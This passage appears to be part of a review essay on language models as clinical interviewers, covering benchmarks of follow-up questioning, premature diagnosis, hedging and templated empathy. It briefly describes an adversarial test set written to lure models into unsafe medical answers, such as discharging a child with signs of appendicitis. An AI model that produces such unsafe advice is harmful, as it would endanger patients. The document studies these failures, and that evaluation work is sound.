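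The comparison favours GPT-4o in two ways. GPT-4o was shown which of the ten facts were still missing, while the form's order was fixed in advance. The researchers also programmed the guarded patients to reveal more when the interviewer asked again, which rewards follow-up questions. The 30-point gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic, but it shows that a model from 2024 could choose useful follow-up questions when the system limited it to one at a time.

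### Broad interviews that stay shallow

When Shi and colleagues let GPT-4o write its own questions, it obtained 88.0 per cent of the facts that were true of the patients, compared with 38.9 per cent for the clinicians, with about the same number of messages. It noticed a safety concern in nine of its ten interviews, while the clinicians did so in three of their six. But GPT-4o got useful detail about the concern in only three of those nine interviews, compared with two of three for the clinicians. In six of its ten interviews, the patient disclosed something worrying and GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging it.

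These numbers are tiny, and the coverage figures make the clinicians look worse than they probably were. The ten facts were mostly background, such as whether the patient had children or smoked. A psychiatrist with 20 minutes and a possibly suicidal patient might reasonably leave them for later. The difference in follow-up is more worrying because it concerns the most important part of the interview.

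*MentalHospital* measures the share of facts in a patient's case record that the interview brings out, which is closer to the last row of the table above. Human experts brought out 82.35 per cent and medical trainees 78.23 per cent, while GPT-5.5 brought out 69.06 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought out 30.44 per cent. By this measure, some recent models still miss most of what an expert would find.

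Two examples from the same test show that an open question doesn't guarantee depth. A patient mentioned feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like someone whispering in the patient's ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, offered sympathy and asked, "Can you tell me more?" GPT-5.5's interview brought out 90.0 per cent of the facts in the record, and Qwen's brought out 7.5 per cent. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate a contrast, and one question can't explain the whole gap. Still, "tell me more" is useful only if the doctor recognises what needs explaining and follows up when the patient doesn't explain it.

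### Similar accuracy, different questions

A model can also reach the right diagnosis after a poor interview. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to separate diagnostic accuracy from interview quality. It uses five clinical profiles for each of 23 psychiatric disorders and gives each profile to three different invented people, for a total of 345 simulated patients.

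The patient opens with one complaint and reveals everything else only when the doctor asks about it. For each question, the simulator picks the one item in the hidden profile that the question is most directly about and passes only that item to the language model that writes the reply, so the patient can't reveal a symptom the doctor hasn't asked about. If nothing matches, the patient expresses uncertainty or says they haven't noticed anything like that. At every turn, the doctor model also lists the diagnoses it is considering, and it can stop at any point within a limit of 20 turns.

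The test scores each question from 0 to 1, based on the share of symptoms asked about that would help the doctor choose between its own candidate diagnoses or are required for one of them. Asking about a symptom the patient has already confirmed or denied lowers the score. Evidence sufficiency, also from 0 to 1, measures how much of the required evidence the interview has collected for the doctor's final diagnosis, even if that diagnosis is wrong.

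Shin and colleagues ran everything twice, once with GPT 5.6 Terra playing the patient and judging the interview, and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. The table gives the results in that order.

| Doctor model | Question score | Turns | Evidence sufficiency | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 15.06 / 10.57 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 73.91 / 69.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.55 / 0.50 | 7.30 / 6.19 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 71.14 / 73.62 |
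| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 8.41 / 6.93 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 75.94 / 77.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 / 0.20 | 19.37 / 18.89 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 41.45 / 45.80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.32 / 0.30 | 11.50 / 10.38 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 46.09 / 50.87 |

With GPT 5.6 Terra as the patient, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were within three points of each other on accuracy, but GPT 5.4 took twice as many turns. In one interview with an anxious patient, for example, Gemini got a perfect question score and reached the correct diagnosis in seven turns. In another, GPT 5.4 also reached the correct diagnosis, but it asked again about uncontrollable worry, which the patient had described at the start. It used all 20 turns, though it had narrowed its candidates to the right ones by the fifth.

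Llama and Qwen were also close on accuracy but failed in different ways. Llama asked the least useful questions and nearly always reached the turn limit. Qwen stopped much sooner, with the least evidence. In one interview, it had settled on major depression by the seventh turn. Two turns later, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people with ideas unprompted, which pointed to bipolar II disorder. Qwen kept asking about depression and diagnosed it, with a perfect score for evidence sufficiency. In the GPT 5.6 Terra runs, 19 per cent of Qwen's interviews and 30 per cent of Llama's ended like this, with a wrong diagnosis that the collected evidence seemed to support. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports the same weakness outside psychiatry, where models often miss the findings that would distinguish one illness from another.

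The question score is a poor measure of depth. The formula in the paper's appendix would give no credit for asking the man in the invented interview "In what way?", because he has already confirmed that he sleeps badly. It would probably give none for a question purely about duration either, because it counts only symptoms. Evidence sufficiency does include duration and the effect on the patient's life, which may be why GPT 5.4 scored lower than Gemini for its questions but slightly higher for its evidence. Two psychiatrists rated a sample of the questions, and their ratings correlated moderately with the score (0.46). But their criteria matched the formula, including lower marks for returning to settled information, so the correlation doesn't show that the score measures depth.

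DIPSY can't measure how much information is lost when a doctor asks several questions at once, because it instructs the doctor model to ask about exactly one thing at a time. Even if the model disobeyed, the simulated patient would answer only one part. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests online consultations, instead instructs its simulated patient to answer every explicit question in a turn. Asking several questions at once would therefore lose a great deal of information in DIPSY but almost none in *TeleMedBench*. Real patients presumably fall somewhere in between.

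### When the patient has to volunteer the facts

Most people who consult a chat model about their health describe the problem in their own words, and anything they leave out stays out unless the model asks. An Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues tested the effect of this by having members of the public act out medical scenarios with chat models. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that the models were highly accurate when given the scenarios directly, but that when laypeople described the same scenarios to them, accuracy at identifying the condition fell by more than half, to the level people managed without a chat model.

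The summary attributes the gap to people's difficulty in supplying the necessary context. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of about 11,000 real health conversations with chat models, also concludes that people may leave out context unintentionally. But participants in a scenario study are describing somebody else's illness. They may do this worse than real patients describe their own, or better, because they have the relevant facts written down in front of them.

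*Towards Better Health Conversations* also cites research in which models performed much worse when they received information over several turns than when they had it all at the start. A model could therefore ask the right follow-up question and still use the answer poorly.

### Do current models still stack their questions?

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no count of questions per turn to compare with the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chen and colleagues recorded for ChatGPT in 2023. One reason may be that researchers tend to forbid models from asking several questions at once. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) and *CaRT* (2025) both prompt the doctor model to ask only one question at a time, as DIPSY does. Researchers may include this rule because they expect models to ask several at once without it, but a test that includes the rule can't show whether models still would.

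The closest thing to recent evidence is a remark by Shi and colleagues that GPT-4o "tended to ask two things at once", though they give no rate. In their example, GPT-4o asks whether the patient has ever spoken to a doctor about the anxiety, "or is this your first time seeking support?" They counted this as inviting elaboration, though both halves ask for the same yes-or-no fact. That coding may explain why GPT-4o scored higher than the clinicians for inviting elaboration (41 per cent against 27) even though it began far more of its questions in yes-or-no form (77 per cent against 34).

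*MedPI* (2026) would be a better place to count questions per turn. It contains 7,097 conversations between AI doctors and patients, and its doctor prompt specifies "a normal, patient-centred medical conversation" with no limit on the number of questions in a turn.

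## How often do models conclude too early?

The first ChatGPT doctor that Chen and colleagues built in 2023 reached a diagnosis in fewer than five turns. An interview that short isn't always a bad one, because whether it ended too early depends on what another question could have changed.

Human doctors also conclude too early. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of diagnosing patients who have several conditions at once, cites a 2005 study by Graber and colleagues of diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Premature closure was the most common cognitive factor in those errors.

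### What one more question is worth

Suppose 1,000 patients come in with low mood, of whom 100 have bipolar disorder and 900 have depression. The doctor can ask whether they have ever had a spell of unusual elation. Suppose the question has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that 80 of the 100 bipolar patients say yes, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that 810 of the 900 others say no. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

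| Answer | Bipolar disorder | Depression | Chance of bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 90 | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |
| No | 20 | 810 | 20 ÷ 830 = 2% |

The chance was 10 per cent before the question, so the doctor learns a lot from either answer. But depression is still the more likely diagnosis in both rows. A doctor who always names the most likely diagnosis would diagnose all 1,000 patients with depression and be right about 900 of them, with or without the question.

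The benefit comes from asking a second question when a patient says yes. Suppose the doctor asks those 170 patients whether they sleep very little without feeling tired. If this question is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first question's, 64 bipolar patients and 9 others will say yes again, and the chance of bipolar disorder among them is 88 per cent. If the doctor changed the diagnosis for those 73 patients, the doctor would be right 955 times. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a patient who misunderstands one question about elation may well misunderstand the next.

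Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of premature closure. In this example, a model that never asks about elation still scores 90 per cent. To detect premature closure, researchers have to know what information the model lacked when it reached its conclusion.

### Answering when no answer is safe

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on questions the models should not have answered directly. The paper defines premature closure broadly, as giving an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask for more information, decline, or send the person to urgent care.

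One of their tests used 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and AfriMed-QA. The researchers removed the correct option from half of the questions and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still picked a wrong option about 70 per cent of the time.

In the other two tests, Handler and colleagues asked for free-text replies. One used 861 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, that physicians had tagged by how much context they contained. The other used 191 queries that physicians had written to lure models into unsafe answers. When one of these queries described a five-year-old with fever and textbook signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics, only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

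The table shows how often each model concluded too early, first with a baseline prompt and then with a safety prompt. It omits the AfriMed-QA results, which were within five points of the MedQA results.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed (%) | HealthBench (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
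| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

The HealthBench column understates the problem because it includes 250 questions that already contained enough context, where a direct answer was right and couldn't count as premature. On the 181 questions that were vague but seemed low-risk, the baseline rate ranged from 73 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 96 per cent for DeepSeek R1, but on the 180 that were vague but possibly urgent, it was only 5 to 36 per cent.

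Handler and colleagues conclude that models notice signs of danger but not missing context when nothing seems alarming. That may be right, but the two groups of questions were graded by different criteria. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without seeking clarification, and failed an urgent one if it gave advice without appropriate escalation. A model could therefore pass the urgent questions by sending everyone to hospital without asking anything. The results show that these models are much better at referring people to care than at asking them questions.

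This matters for psychiatry because someone who writes only that they have been feeling down will look low-risk. The doctor can't know whether that person is low-risk without asking about suicide.

The baseline prompt may also have encouraged models to conclude too early, since it included an instruction to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". Many developers would write something similar, so the test is still realistic, but the percentages describe how the models behave under that instruction.

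### What the safety prompt changed

For the exam questions, the safety prompt told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was correct. The average rate of wrongly picking an option fell from about 70 to 48 per cent. Grok 3 improved most but also became less accurate on the questions that still had a correct option. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

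For the free-text questions, the safety prompt told the models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and, if they lacked information, to "express that uncertainty clearly rather than speculating". With this prompt, premature closure fell by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 points on the adversarial queries. On questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred people onwards in about 3.5 per cent of cases under both prompts, so the safety prompt didn't make them needlessly cautious there.

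Every model still failed on more than half of the adversarial queries. The improvement on the vague low-risk questions can't have been very large either. Even if GPT-5.4's whole gain on HealthBench had come from those questions, the model would still have answered about half of them without asking for clarification.

A likely reason is that the safety prompt never told the models to ask the patient anything. In one published example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors without context. Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice when it had the baseline prompt. With the safety prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, recommended seeing a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The second reply is safer, but a doctor would want to know when the tremors happen and what medicines the patient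 takes.

### Psychiatric notes with missing information

The test closest to a psychiatric interview, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. The researchers divided each note into up to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms, followed by the patient's history and examinations. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. A third settled disagreements.

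Even with the whole note and instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5.4 diagnosed about 70 per cent of the cases that the psychiatrists considered insufficient. It also declined to diagnose 14 per cent of the sufficient ones. Mistral 3.1, a smaller open model, diagnosed only 24 per cent of the insufficient cases but declined 58 per cent of the sufficient ones. Models that diagnosed fewer of the insufficient cases generally also declined more of the sufficient ones unnecessarily.

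The team also showed the models the notes section by section. When only the presenting symptoms were available, the prompt asked for a diagnosis but mentioned that more information might follow. GPT-5.4 requested more information in about a quarter of the cases where it should have, Claude Opus 4.6 in over half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. When a different prompt told the models to request whatever was missing, they made fewer premature diagnoses but missed many more diagnoses altogether.

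Presacan and colleagues found that diagnoses made at the right time were more accurate than premature ones. Their labels are probably lenient, because the psychiatrists had read the whole note before deciding which section was enough. But only about 9 per cent of the notes were insufficient, so GPT-5.4's 70 per cent figure is based on roughly a hundred cases.

### Evidence that arrives a piece at a time

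The diagnostic benchmark MINT tests the effect of timing more directly. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one turn at a time. In one condition, the model received the diagnostic question and answer options at the start and was told to wait until it had enough information to answer, though it could change its answer later. In the other, it received the same pieces in the same order but got the question only at the end.

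The table gives accuracy on the MedQA cases for three of the models. Med42 is an open model trained for medicine.

| Model | Whole case at once (%) | Question first: first answer (%) | Question first: final answer (%) | Question last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

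GPT-5-mini had enough medical knowledge to diagnose most of these patients, but it lost almost 20 points by answering too soon. Fang and colleagues report that over 55 per cent of answers came within the first two turns. They present this as a general result, but the plot behind it covers only GPT-5-mini, and the models varied widely. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered at turn 6.5 on average and GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7, while Med42-v2-70B always answered on the first turn. Claude sometimes waited too long, giving no final answer in 22 per cent of the MedQA cases, and the accuracy figures seem to leave these cases out.

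The models often corrected themselves when given more evidence. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one 20 per cent of the time and a right answer to a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. MINT keeps supplying evidence after the model answers, but a real patient may close the chat after receiving a diagnosis, before the model can correct it.

Some kinds of evidence, such as laboratory results, also seem to trigger an early answer. When Fang and colleagues placed laboratory results on the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that turn in 75 per cent of cases. When the results came on turn five or ten, the figure was 13.9 or 8.3 per cent, respectively. The paper describes a pool of 249 cases for this experiment, but the percentages match 27, 5 and 3 out of 36, so the effect may rest on far fewer cases. Psychiatry also has few laboratory results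 that could have this effect.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 published medical cases one observation at a time. Each case ended as soon as the model chose one of ten diagnoses, so it could not change its answer. They marked the point in each case when the evidence first ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered before that point 99 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the much newer Qwen3.8-27B. The larger and later models answered too early less often, but they often waited after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered.

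Letting the models reason at length before each decision made them answer too early more often. In this "thinking" mode, Qwen3.8-27B answered early in 94 per cent of cases, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 37 per cent. It isn't clear that this happens generally. Presacan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a small thinking budget, diagnosed slightly fewer of the psychiatric cases that had too little information for a diagnosis (18.9 per cent instead of 24.2). A larger budget removed most of that improvement.

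Feng and colleagues also forced the models to wait until the marked point. Among the cases that a model had answered early, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points. A real clinic could not do this, because it would have to know in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. The marked points are also less reliable than the psychiatrists' labels. Three language models chose them, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Another model and five graduate students with medical backgrounds then checked them.

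### When the model has to ask for the evidence

In all of these timed tests, the model receives the next piece of evidence whether or not it would have requested it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) instead required models to request evidence themselves. It tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, which followed the patient from a first visit to long-term treatment planning. At every turn, the model could request one item, such as a biopsy result, or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

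The models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the third. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third, so many models chose a treatment without looking at the genetic results that should have guided it. Overall accuracy averaged 56 per cent, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68 per cent.

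Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a model that knows more about blood cancer will also know better what to request. A good doctor also shouldn't order every available test, but the fall in the third round is hard to justify because that round contained the decisive results.

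Early mistakes tended to last. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully correct by the third round. About half of the initially correct diagnoses also lost full credit by then, mostly because the model didn't give the precise subtype required in that round rather than because it changed its diagnosis.

These failures were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, scored 91 per cent of the available reasoning traces as high quality and found errors such as premature closure in only 8.8 per cent. The list of errors excluded incomplete workups, which the study measured separately. A reader could still easily find a model's argument convincing without noticing that the model had failed to request a test or, in a psychiatric interview, had never asked about past elation.

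### Waiting too long

A model can also gather enough evidence and then fail to use it. *MedRoundsQA* turns 1,387 exam and journal cases into conversations of up to 20 turns between a doctor model and a simulated patient. The paper also reviews 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a wrong diagnosis. In 40 per cent, the model had gathered enough evidence but hedged or gave general advice about further tests. In 30 per cent, it never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. In another 13 per cent, it gave a broad diagnosis when the case supported a more specific one.

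These older models, at least, failed more often by hedging than by missing a decisive question. But the test requires a single diagnosis, so "it could be X or Y" counts as wrong. Some HealthBench questions reward that kind of answer. It may also be the honest answer in a first psychiatric interview, as Waldinger and Jacobson accept. Hedging is a fault when the patient has already given enough information to decide.

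Accuracy levelled off after about 6 to 12 turns for most models, even though their questions stayed on topic, so longer interviews didn't solve the problem. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians averaged 48 per cent accuracy in 7.3 turns, while five models averaged 27 per cent in 12.3 turns. The physicians presumably did better because they chose better questions. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, stopped after 5.3 turns and was right in 25 per cent of cases.

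This comparison also shows why *MedRoundsQA*'s "early termination" figures need careful interpretation. They count every interview that ends before the 20-turn limit, but ending early isn't in itself a mistake. The evidence sufficiency score that Shin and colleagues use for psychiatric interviews is a better measure of whether a model concludes too early.

### How far can these tests stand in for an interview?

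Multiple-choice tests can show that a model will answer when it shouldn't, but they don't predict well how it will behave in conversation. In Handler and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least likely to pick an option when none was correct, but it was second worst on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the adversarial queries. A developer who chose a model by its exam results could easily choose the wrong one.

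Answer options also make diagnosis easier by suggesting possibilities. In *MedRoundsQA*, removing them lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points even when the model saw the whole case. A list that includes bipolar disorder reminds the model to consider it, but when the man with low mood describes his symptoms, the model has to think of it without a list.

The free-text tests avoid this problem but depend on models to mark the answers. Handler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, though both were also among the five models tested. The main results come from GPT-5.4, which gave itself the lowest rate of premature closure on HealthBench but gave Claude the lowest rate on the adversarial queries. The two judges agreed fairly well (0.69, where 1 is perfect), but both could be making the same mistakes.

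Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of marking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. In *MedRoundsQA*, GPT-4o matched the majority view of three physicians on 88 to 90 per cent of diagnoses. But checking a diagnosis against a known answer is easier than deciding whether a reply came too soon, so these figures offer only limited reassurance about the HealthBench results.

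The adversarial percentages also can't be generalized to ordinary use. Those queries come from HealthBench Professional. According to its abstract, as reproduced on the aggregator site Wizwand, OpenAI deliberately selected examples that were difficult for its own recent models. Difficult examples were about 3.5 times as common in the final set as among the candidates.

Models can give the same premature answer for different reasons. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that one model may be wrongly confident in its diagnosis, while another has low confidence but answers anyway because it favours being responsive. The paper suggests testing models on pairs of cases, one answerable and one with too little information, and recording their confidence and what they do. In a pair about low mood, only one version might mention the elated spell in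 the spring. Given the other version, a good interviewer would ask about elation, and a test that allows questions would show whether the model does too.

Newer models may already do better. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as better at asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. Search Engine Journal reports that the evaluation covered 3,500 responses, and that OpenAI found the model failed to ask for context less often than older models or physicians did. OpenAI had not published these results for outside review, and they concern health questions in general rather than psychiatric interviews.

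*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) comes closer to a real interview. It tested PsyCIDRA, a system that combines two language model agents to help experts with psychiatric assessment, with 101 human participants. Two psychologists independently judged the quality and safety of the interviews. They also judged whether each transcript supported the working diagnosis, a direct check for premature closure that doesn't rely on answer options or a model judge.

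## How formulaic is the empathy of chat models?

The ChatGPT doctor of 2023 kept telling patients "I understand your feelings", which is easy to spot in the transcripts. Repetition is harder to notice when the words change but the replies do the same things in the same order. For example, people writing about a divorce and an exam might both get an apology, a summary of their problem and some tips. To measure this kind of repetition, researchers have to label each sentence by what it does for the other person, regardless of its topic.

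In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,265 replies from six chat models and 1,290 written by people. All the replies were to Reddit posts, mostly from people seeking support. The team distinguishes ten "tactics", their term for the things a sentence can do.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
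| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal | R | "That was out of your control" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Self-disclosure | – | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | – | "Can I do anything to help?" |
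| Questioning | – | "How are you feeling?" |

One sentence can contain several tactics. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. "I understand your feelings" would probably also count as validation, since the codebook gives "I hear you" as an example.

A formulaic reply can still be specific to the person. Paraphrasing restates what the person wrote, so a model could mention every detail of someone's divorce and still follow a formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues similarly say that the replies are not like an automated voicemail message.

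### The template

The team found that most of the models' replies follow a template, a fixed pattern of tactics. Its shortest version is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`, where the caret marks the start of the reply, a question mark makes an item optional, square brackets allow any of the letters inside, and a plus sign means one or more. The reply may open with an emotional expression (X), then it paraphrases (P), validates (V) or does both in any order. It may add another emotional expression or some empowerment (E) before it gives advice (A) or information (I) or paraphrases again.

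Here is an invented reply to the man from the first example, who felt down and had lost interest in things.

| Sentence | Tactics | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry that / you've been feeling this low." | X, P | `X?`, then `[PV]+` |
| "It's understandable that / you're worried about losing interest in everything." | V, P | `[PV]+` |
| "You're stronger than you think." | E | `[XE]?` |
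| "You could try going to bed at the same time every night." | A | `[AIP]+` |
| "Regular sleep can lift your mood." | I | `[AIP]+` |
| "It might also help to talk to a therapist." | A | `[AIP]+` |
| "You're not alone in this." | V | not matched |

The reply becomes the sequence XPVPEAIAV. The template matches the first eight of its nine letters, or 89 per cent of the reply. Longer versions of the template add a part for validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal, which would also cover the last sentence. The longest version includes that part and a further round of advice twice.

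No version has a place for a question. A reply that opened with "How long have you felt like this?" wouldn't match at all.

### How many replies fit

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared model and human replies in two sets. In the smaller set, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 posts, and 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. In the larger set, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B answered 1,000 posts, and the human replies were the top-voted comments of at least 100 words on the same posts.

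In the table, "matched" is the share of replies that fit the pattern, and "covered" is the average share of a matching reply that the pattern accounts for. The figures for the longest version include replies that a shorter version matches from beginning to end.

| Writer | Shortest version: matched / covered (%) | Longest version: matched / covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 61.0 / 46.7 | 40.3 / 81.7 |
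| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 / 50.1 | 83.2 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 / 58.3 | 85.1 / 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1 / 60.1 | 90.1 / 92.1 |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7 / 44.8 | 6.4 / 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 / 49.8 | 68.9 / 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9 / 55.1 | 82.9 / 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.9 / 35.6 | 59.9 / 81.1 |

The team developed the template on the smaller set, so the larger one is the fairer test. The models matched the template less often there, but still far more often than the commenters did. Some of the drop may come from labelling errors. People labelled the smaller set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the larger one and was fairly unreliable on some tactics, including validation and reappraisal.

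The shortest version is also easier to match than it appears. Paraphrasing belongs to two of its parts, so "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" would match on its own. At least some of the real matches must likewise contain neither advice nor information, because only 54.6 per cent of Llama 3.3's replies contained advice and 19.6 per cent contained information, so at most 74.2 per cent contained either, yet 87.9 per cent matched. The figures for the longest version are better evidence of a template, because they show that the pattern covers most of what the models wrote.

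In the smaller set, the models used about as many different tactics per reply as the psychology graduates did (an average of 5.1 to 5.5, compared with 5.5), but the models used the same ones almost every time. Each of the three models paraphrased in at least 97 per cent of its replies, validated in at least 90 per cent and gave advice in at least 89 per cent.

The models' replies rarely included a question. Each model wrote 101 replies, and only six of GPT-4 Turbo's, eleven of Llama 3.1's and one of Qwen2.5's contained one. In an example printed in the paper, GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage over a video game had led to self-harm contains six numbered suggestions, including breathing exercises and jumping jacks, but no question about the self-harm. That would be a serious omission in a clinical interview, but the prompt asked for a single "appropriate and empathic response" of 100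 to 150 words and gave no indication that a question would be answered.

### Which people are the models more formulaic than?

The template matched 40 per cent of the psychology graduates' replies and 6 per cent of the Reddit commenters'. These two human groups differ about as much as the graduates and some of the models do, so it is hard to say how formulaic human empathy is.

The instructions explain part of this. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked the graduates to write as a close friend and give the best empathetic response they could, and the graduates' training may have taught them something like the template. The team also couldn't rule out that a few used a chat model. The commenters had no instructions, and 68.2 per cent of them wrote about their own lives. The template doesn't include self-disclosure, so many of their replies were unlikely to match it. The models in the smaller set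 never disclosed anything about themselves, and a chat model shouldn't claim experiences it hasn't had, such as a divorce.

The template also came from a search for patterns in what the models wrote. A similar search of the commenters' replies might have found a human template, perhaps one that starts with "I went through this last year".

None of these people was a clinician talking to a patient. A forum poster usually tells the whole story at once and invites one long reply, whereas a patient may start with a single sentence, and the doctor finds out the rest by asking. These results are therefore better evidence of how models write a sympathetic letter than of how they conduct an interview.

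### Repetition from one turn to the next

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, applied the same ten tactics to conversations. Their measure is stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the speaker's next turn. Suppose a supporter takes three turns:

| Turn | Tactics | Repeated in the next turn |
|---|---|---|
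| 1 | validation, paraphrasing, advice | 2 of 3 (validation, advice) |
| 2 | validation, advice, information | 1 of 3 (validation) |
| 3 | validation, questioning | – |

Three of the six tactics that could have returned did so, and the stickiness is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50.

The team found roughly that in chat models. Stickiness was 0.52 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Llama 2, compared with 0.27 for human supporters. The model figures come from 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support, and the human figure from 50 conversations between people. All three models are old. GPT-3.5-turbo, which Chen and colleagues used for their 2023 doctor chatbot, supplied about three quarters of the pairs of model turns.

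Longer turns have room for more tactics, which raises stickiness by chance alone. Someone who picked two of the ten tactics at random for every turn would repeat 20 per cent of them, and someone who picked four or five would repeat 40 to 50 per cent. The human supporters used about two tactics per turn and averaged 21 words. The paper doesn't give the number of tactics per turn for the three old models, but it does for two small models from the newer Qwen3 family, which it tested separately. Told only to be empathic, these models wrote 70 to 75 words per turn, used about 4.5 tactics and had a stickiness of 0.51 and 0.57. Subtracting the repetition expected by chance leaves about 0.07 for the people and 0.06 and 0.10 for the Qwen3 models. On this rough calculation, most of the gap between the people and the Qwen3 models comes from the models using more tactics per turn.

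Zhan and colleagues partly answer this objection. They compared how often each tactic appeared after a turn that contained it and after a turn that didn't. The previous turn made little difference for people but a large one for the three old models. This suggests that the models do repeat tactics, though a user who kept asking for advice would produce the same result.

The models also asked questions in 25 to 34 per cent of their turns, compared with 42 per cent for people. This gap is much smaller than one would expect from the forum replies, so models seem to ask more questions when someone is there to answer.

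### Why similarity scores miss it

A developer might try to detect repetition by measuring the similarity of consecutive turns with BERTScore, a common measure that uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words in two texts. Consecutive human turns scored 0.865 and consecutive model turns scored 0.858 to 0.860, so by this measure the people were very slightly more repetitive.

This is because BERTScore depends on what a text is about. "You could try a short walk before bed" and "It might help to ring your sister" are both advice, but on different subjects. A supporter who asks about a patient's sister and then expresses sympathy about her has changed tactics but not the subject.

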